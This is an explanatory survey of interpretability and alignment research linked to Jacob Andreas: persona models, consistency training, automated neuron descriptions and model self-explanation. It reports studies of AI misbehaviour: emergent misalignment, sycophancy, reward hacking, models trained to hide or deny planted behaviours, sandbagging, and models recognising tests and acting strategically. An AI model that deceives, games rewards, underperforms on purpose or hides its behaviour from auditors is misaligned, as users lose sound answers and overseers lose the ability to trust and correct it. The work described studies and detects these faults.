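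The basic idea predates both *Simulators* and Andreas's paper. *Simulators* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to a chameleon "that can take the shape of many different agents" soon after its release in 2020. Andreas does not cite janus. He thanks conference reviewers for comments on early versions, and such reviewing takes months, so he had probably written a draft by the time *Simulators* came out. He and janus seem to have developed the idea independently. Janus addressed what prediction means for theories of dangerous AI, while Andreas stated claims that probes and interventions could test.

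Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they "claim no originality" for their ideas and list Andreas and janus first among six predecessors. They also credit both when they introduce Andreas's term "agent model". This documents Andreas's influence, but a reader can't tell from the text how much of the shared influence was his and how much was janus's.

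Marks and colleagues add an account of post-training, the stage at which a company turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They argue that the model has already learned to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about this character, and the model in effect shifts towards the sort of person who would give that answer. This explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice. When the prompts in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour does not appear, because complying with a request is no sign of malice.

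Evidence also comes from inside models. A study of GPT-4o found a feature that controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find such reused features more easily than ones a model learned from scratch, which would make the evidence for their own view look stronger than it is.

They leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the persona, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so this training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Companies also use reinforcement learning on language models, which could give a network goals of its own, with the Assistant as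 a mask. Or it might produce something simpler, such as a mechanism that switches between personas to keep the user engaged, even though no persona has that aim. In either case, a developer could understand the Assistant's character perfectly and still not foresee what the system does.

In an Anthropic experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the user's voice. Researchers gave the model a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's words. In one example, it gave a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the same model usually put both near 50%.

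In reply, Marks and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike a Go program, can already simulate people who pursue goals when post-training begins. Training tends to reuse existing abilities, and nearly all of post-training consists of dialogues in which a helpful person could plausibly give the desired answers. They add that Claude shows few signs of goals outside such dialogues. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote more of the file.

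This explains why persona-based agency would come first, but not why it would remain the only kind. They concede that more post-training leaves more room for other kinds. Their impression is that the persona view predicted behaviour at least as well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### When answers and representations disagree

In a footnote, Andreas objected to earlier work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who had tried to make a model's beliefs more consistent. If a model only takes on one author's beliefs after another, he argued, there may be little point in asking whether its beliefs agree with each other. But he also wrote that many applications need a model of one specific agent rather than a whole population. An assistant that answers factual questions is one such application, and from 2023 his group worked on how well a single model's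 answers agree.

A model's answers can disagree with what a probe predicts from its hidden representations, which some researchers had compared to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this disagreement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were small and old models even then. The gap was largest on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, and the probe was right 71.0% of the time.

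They distinguished three situations that can produce such a gap:

- In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.
- In what earlier authors called deception, both are confident, and only the probe is right.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. The third was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident mistakes. Even there, Liu and colleagues did not take it as evidence that the model intended to mislead, which a mismatch alone cannot show. Averaging the model's answers with the probe's did better than the probe alone in four of six tests, so each contained some information the other lacked.

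The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers outperformed the probe on two of the three datasets. They used only one prompt format per experiment and expected better prompts to change the results considerably. The results therefore do not show how often current models state things that conflict with their representations. The paper's lasting contribution is its warning that a gap between a probe's output and a model's answer has several possible causes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites the paper.

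### Making a model agree with itself

A model's outputs can also contradict each other. When asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may favour one city, yet approve another when asked whether each city is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats these two ways of asking as players in a game, a generator and a discriminator. A coin toss decides whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer, which it picks from a list. The discriminator is shown only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score a point if the guess is right, so they do best by agreeing on which answers count as correct.

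Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has bad equilibria. If the generator offers "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect, and the discriminator labels them the same way, both always win. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the model's initial answers. The generator's payoff becomes

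$$u_G=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_D(v\mid y)-\lambda_G\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_G,\pi_G^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the instruction, $y$ the answer, and $\pi_G$ and $\pi_D$ the two players' strategies. The last term measures how far the generator has moved from its starting strategy $\pi_G^{(1)}$, and $\lambda_G$ sets the size of the penalty. The discriminator has a matching payoff. A program adjusts both strategies over 5,000 rounds and then ranks the answers, without changing the model's weights.

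On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, this raised the accuracy of the model LLaMA-7B from 47.3% to 58.3%, above the 56.0% of a version nine times its size. Most of the gain came from the generator's starting point, which compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one. Jacob and colleagues tested this comparison without the game, and it scored 56.5%. On school mathematics, the game did about as well as taking a majority vote among the model's answers.

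The game handles one question at a time and does not change the model. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried to change the model itself. Afra Feyza Akyürek of Boston University led the project, with Ekin Akyürek and Andreas among the co-authors. The model writes some statements, then others that follow from them or contradict them, and estimates how likely each is to be true. A program picks the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no contradiction, and the researchers train the model on the result.

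Suppose the model gives "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" a 60% chance of being true, and "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan" a 90% chance. The two statements cannot both be true. Accepting only the first scores $0.6\times0.1=0.06$, accepting only the second scores $0.4\times0.9=0.36$, and rejecting both scores 0.04. The program therefore labels the first statement false, even though the model gave it a better than even chance of being true.

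With no outside information, this procedure raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on CREAK from 71.7% to 83.5%. Accuracy reached only 77.5% without the check for contradictions, so the check seems to help. But training on the initial statements alone gave 80.0%, and its difference from the full method is within the variation between runs.

Akyürek and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that a model can improve by learning from its own text if its answers to related questions are right often enough and a correct related answer helps it enough with the question at hand. For example, if the related answers are right 80% of the time, a correct one must make the right answer to the original question at least 1.25 times as likely. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that is mostly wrong about a subject.

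### Consistency as a general goal

By 2026, members of the group were proposing consistency as a general aim of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually judge a model's answers one at a time, which hides faults that only show up when someone compares them. They propose a consistency function that scores several inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ together:

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})=\mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n})\rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right]-1$$

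$R$ is a relation between the inputs, and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The function is 0 when the outputs satisfy this rule and $-1$ when they break it. A developer can add it to an ordinary training objective. Deductive closure training is a special case in which contradictory statements should receive opposite verdicts. Another case requires a model's description of its own behaviour to match that behaviour. The paper cites the deductive closure paper but neither the consensus game nor *Cognitive Dissonance*, so those two are linked to the proposal more clearly by shared authorship than by any acknowledged influence.

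Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. $R$ holds when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and $S$ holds when the answers mean the same thing. If a model gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, but answers 14 when a user suggests it, the function returns $-1$. If the model answers 14 both times, the function returns 0 even though 14 is wrong, because it only compares the two answers with each other.

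Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained for consistency could avoid contradictions by giving empty, cautious answers, so they recommend also rewarding helpful and specific ones. They raise another worry that bears on the persona debate, which is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. This could help it recognise tests and behave strategically. They reply that a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee, but this assumes that the training produces honest descriptions.

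They also cite evidence that such training can make sycophancy worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave open models one of several faults, making 108 faulty models in all, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a test) and emergent misalignment, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy. Two of the seven methods train a model to ignore the user's opinion, much as the position paper proposes. The faults were artificial, however, and Alex Irpan and colleagues had reported in 2025 that one of those two methods helps against sycophancy.

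Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that depend on a prompt's wording and strengthens already stable ones. For methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, they proved that misbehaviour increases if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. Developers could check for this before training. In the experiments, however, most of the changes occurred where scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so the check would have missed them.

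## Automated descriptions of what networks compute

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has already thought of, such as whether a beaker is empty. In automated interpretation, a program instead takes one part of a network and searches for a description of the inputs that part responds to. Andreas and his collaborators first did this for single neurons. A neuron computes one number, called its activation, for each input or, in an image network, for each region of a picture.

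### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu, then at Stanford, and Andreas extended Network Dissection, which Bau, Torralba and others had published in 2017. Network Dissection uses photographs in which people have labelled every pixel, for example as "water" or "blue". It gives each neuron the label whose pixels best match the places where the neuron is most active. Mu and Andreas's method can also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, so it can describe a neuron as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

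The measure of a match between a neuron $n$ and a description $C$ is their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{\text{pixels where } n \text{ is active and } C \text{ applies}}{\text{pixels where } n \text{ is active or } C \text{ applies}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, and 60 of these are among the 200 labelled "water". The score for "water" is $60/240=0.25$. If 90 of the water pixels are also blue, and the neuron is inactive on all 90, then "water AND NOT blue" covers only 110 pixels and scores $60/150=0.40$. There are too many formulas to try all of them, so the program keeps the ten best at each length and extends those by one label.

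In a network that recognises scenes, allowing up to ten labels instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. That is still a poor match, but some descriptions changed completely. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", and the longer formula showed that it responds to many kinds of sports fields, though not football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things.

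They also examined a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Several of its neurons amounted to crude rules, such as one that favoured "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula matched a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active. In the image network, a better match went with higher accuracy, so a neuron that is easy to describe does not necessarily work well.

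La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticised the method for covering only a neuron's highest activations and extended it to lower ones. The method is also limited to a fixed list of labels. One neuron responded to vertical rails, which nobody had labelled in the photographs, so the best available formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

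### MILAN

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit by generating descriptions in ordinary English. Their method, MILAN, first collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and masks everything except the regions where it is active. It then looks for the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with this set of regions $E$:

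$$\mathrm{MILAN}(E)=\arg\max_d\,\big[\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)\big]$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. Subtracting the second term penalises vague descriptions. Suppose people would call a neuron's regions "green areas" 4% of the time and "grass near animals" 3% of the time, but use the first phrase for 2% of all neurons and the second for 0.03%. "Green areas" is twice as likely for this neuron as for neurons in general, and "grass near animals" is 100 times as likely, so MILAN chooses "grass near animals". In practice, the researchers gave the second term a weight of only 0.2, because at full weight it also penalised common words such as "the" and produced clumsy English.

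Two small networks estimate the probabilities. To train them, the researchers paid online workers to describe what each neuron's regions had in common. The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, contains three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models.

They then tested MILAN on networks it had not been trained on, scoring how close its descriptions were in meaning to the human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and at most 0.03 for compositional explanations, whose long formulas and small vocabulary lower their scores. MILAN made some mistakes, such as describing a neuron that responds to brass instruments as "noodle dishes". The researchers regarded the comparison as a sanity check and argued that the real test was whether the descriptions were useful.

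In one such test, the researchers deliberately gave a classifier a flaw by putting the object's name in the corner of half its training images. Its accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but 58.8% on images with random names in the corner. Of the 1,024 neurons examined, MILAN described 300 with words such as "text" or "letter". Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers did not use misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete, and less than 1 point when they chose neurons without looking at the descriptions. The deletions fixed only part of the problem, but the improvement shows that the descriptions identified neurons that contributed to the errors.

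Other researchers have reused the MILANNOTATIONS dataset. *DeViL* (2023) trained a different describer on it and scored slightly higher than MILAN, 0.382 against 0.362. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such methods, pointed out that the need for a hand-made dataset limits what MILAN can describe. Later methods for vision networks, including the one in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, avoid this limitation by using general-purpose models that need no further training.

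### Neurons in language models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) brought neuron descriptions to wide attention among alignment researchers. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2. The method has three steps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. GPT-4 first receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each word and writes a short explanation. It then predicts how active the neuron would be on some text, given only the explanation. Finally, the explanation is scored on how well these predictions match the real activations.

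The second and third steps take the place of MILAN's comparison to human descriptions, so nobody has to label anything. A good score means that the explanation lets a reader predict the neuron's activations. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of those neurons were not very interesting. It also warned that these explanations describe how a neuron's activations correlate with the input text and leave out how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

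Jing Huang and colleagues tested this weakness the same year. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the text its explanation covered and no other text, and whether changing the neuron affected how GPT-2 handled the concept in the explanation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect. MILAN's descriptions had passed a causal test in its deletion experiment, although a much narrower one.

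It is unclear how much the OpenAI project owes to MILAN, which came out more than a year earlier. The project's statement of contributions credits Nick Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders with the first version of the simulation and scoring. Such statements cover only a project's own members, so MILAN's absence from this one proves little. Later researchers credit the two projects differently. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) cites only Bills and colleagues when introducing the automated approach, while Andreas's own group cites both MILAN and the OpenAI work.

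Andreas's influence is much clearer at Transluce, the laboratory that Schwettmann co-founded. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about 5 cents each. They write that they build on Bills and colleagues, but they also cite MILAN as a precedent for open-ended descriptions. They cite MILAN again, along with Mu and Andreas's work, as evidence that the examples that most activate a neuron are informative, and they thank Andreas for comments on a draft.

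Their main improvement was to generate many candidate explanations and keep the best. For one neuron, candidates such as "specific terms related to technical information" scored close to zero, while one that listed word fragments including "ab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. To make this practical, they trained a small model to do the simulation and another to write explanations like the highest-scoring ones.

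On 100 neurons, the automated explanations scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could revise each one to improve its score. The simulator had been trained on automated explanations, which may have favoured them, but they also scored higher with a simulator that lacked this training, by 0.38 to 0.34. Choi and colleagues caution that a trained simulator could start to give higher scores to explanations that people find harder to understand. They scored the explanations mainly on text that activates a neuron strongly, so the result is little evidence of how well the explanations describe weaker activations.

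### From describing to experimenting

When features usually occur together, highly activating examples cannot show which of them a neuron responds to. If every image that activates a neuron shows an animal on grass, the neuron might respond to the grass, the animal or the combination. An experimenter could test this by removing the animal from a picture and measuring the activation again.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, with Andreas and Torralba, had language models describe functions by experimenting on them. They began with FIND (2023), a benchmark of artificial numeric and text functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some include noise or behave differently on part of their range. A language model chooses inputs, observes the outputs and revises its description. The models could sometimes work out a function's structure, but tended to capture the overall behaviour and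 miss local details.

MAIA (2024), by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and others, applies the same idea to real vision networks. A model that handles both images and text writes short programs that call tools to find highly activating images, generate new images and edit existing ones. MAIA extends OpenAI's method with these tools and repeated experiments. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) discuss the two methods together in *Automated Interpretability*, class notes published on the website of Bau's laboratory.

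To investigate the grass neuron, MAIA might first retrieve the images that activate the neuron most and propose that it detects animals. It would then generate images of a cow in a meadow, a cow in a barn and an empty meadow, and measure the neuron's activation for each. If only the cow in the meadow produced a high activation, MAIA would revise its hypothesis to grass near animals. It might then replace the cow with a tractor to test whether the neuron responds to any object on grass.

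MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both for real neurons and for artificial ones with known behaviour. Like human researchers, though, MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew a conclusion from too few experiments. Rott Shaham's 2025 paper with Andreas and Torralba addresses this with an agent that checks whether its explanation matches the vision model's behaviour and runs more experiments if it does not. This check improved the results on 130 models built to depend on known visual attributes.

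However, repeated experiments are expensive. Choi and colleagues said they used a simpler procedure partly because of the cost of long exchanges with an explainer.

### Models that explain themselves

In all of these methods, one system describes another. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could learn to describe itself, and whether it would do so better than another model could. Belinda Li and Andreas both list affiliations with MIT and Transluce on the paper. The researchers trained their simulator by Choi and colleagues' method, so they were using work from Transluce that had itself drawn on ideas from Andreas's collaborators.

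They trained models to answer three types of question:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- If a hidden representation is replaced with one from another sentence, does the output change, and to what? (An example is inserting a representation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of".)
- If part of the prompt is removed, such as a hint that the answer is B, does the model's answer change, and to what?

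Existing interpretability tools supply the correct answers. For the first question these are automatically generated descriptions of the kind discussed above, and for the other two they are the results of running the experiment. If $T(M,q)$ is the tool's answer to question $q$ about the target model $M$, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\right]$$

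where $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. The target itself stays fixed, and the explainer is either a copy of it or a different model. A trained copy is no longer quite the same model as the target, so Li and colleagues use "self-explanation" loosely.

The table shows how often each explainer's full answer was exactly right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

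| Explainer | Replacing a representation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training matters most. The untrained model almost never explained itself correctly, which is a good reason not to trust the explanations that ordinary models give of themselves. The researchers call the copy's lead over Llama "privileged access". On the hint questions, though, a copy can easily find the right answer by working out what it would reply without the hint. This gives it an advantage over another model, but it need not involve any knowledge of internal mechanisms.

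The feature descriptions are a better test, since the explainer receives only a vector and its layer number. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, its trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 on features left out of training. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers converted the vectors to its format. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1, so closely related models did just as well as the target's own copy. The advantage seems to come from having internal representations similar to the target's, which a different model can also have.

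Some of the training answers are also poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score and found the reference description at fault in about 44% of them. For a feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than", the reference mentioned "computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts. An explainer can evidently do better than some of its training data. But Huang and colleagues' objection still applies to the feature descriptions, because an explainer trained on correlational descriptions will produce more of them. It does not apply to the other two question types, where the training answers come from interventions.

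### Introspective interpretability and its critics

Li argues more broadly for this approach in a post called *Introspective Interpretability*. The post is dated 5 February 2024, but Li probably wrote it in February 2026, because it discusses the self-explanation experiments, which came out in late 2025.

Li defines a model as introspective if its descriptions of itself are accurate, causally tied to its behaviour, and better than another model could produce with the same resources and access to the same inputs and outputs. The causal tie means that training that changes either the descriptions or the behaviour also changes the other. Li gives the example of a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it. An introspective model would report the user's influence when asked, and if further training removed that influence, its report would change too.

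Li's main argument is that most interpretability tools need specialists, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a follow-up question. Self-explanation may also need less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing itself, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own final performance, which was lower. Li also hopes that training a model's behaviour to match its explanations would make the model more predictable and easier to control, an idea similar to the consistency training that Pres, Li and colleagues propose.

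Li claims that introspective methods are by definition better than external ones. This is true only because a model must beat external explainers to count as introspective, so the important question is how many kinds of explanation meet that condition. Li calls this an open question. A practical difficulty is that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, which would make the explanations it has just learned out of date.

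In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about methods in which a second model describes a target model's hidden representations in words. On the usual benchmarks, the second model could do well from the input text alone, without access to the target's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the second model rather than in the target. A fluent and correct description is therefore weak evidence that it draws on the target's representations.

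Belinda Li's experiments answer part of this objection. The feature questions contain no input text, and training a second model on the same answers is the kind of control that Millicent Li's results suggest is needed. The objection applies more strongly to the hint questions, because they consist entirely of text. Belinda Li and colleagues advise checking self-explanations against other methods when much is at stake, and warn that a model that understands itself better might also be better at deception.

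### Introspection adapters

A similar method came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in April 2026. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to report habits they had picked up in training. They made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a planted behaviour, such as acting as a car mechanic who downplays safety problems. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of additional weights) that makes any of these versions describe its behaviour when asked.

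They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. In a model with 52 planted behaviours that all served to exploit a scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 but never the underlying aim.

The method also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of responses from two such models described something like this, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that did not deliberately underperform. When applied to the original Llama, the adapter often produced false reports of behaviours from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the method achieves introspection in the strict sense, which would require the kind of comparison with other models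 that Li and colleagues made.

Despite the resemblance, the paper does not credit Andreas's group, and it cites nothing by Andreas or Belinda Li. It says it builds on a 2025 method by Avichal Goel, Yoon Kim and other MIT researchers, which Li's post describes as concurrent with the self-explanation work. Both projects also cite Felix Binder and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models to predict their own behaviour. The adapters therefore draw on work from MIT, but there is no evidence that this influence came from Andreas's group. A shared source and parallel development could explain the similarity.
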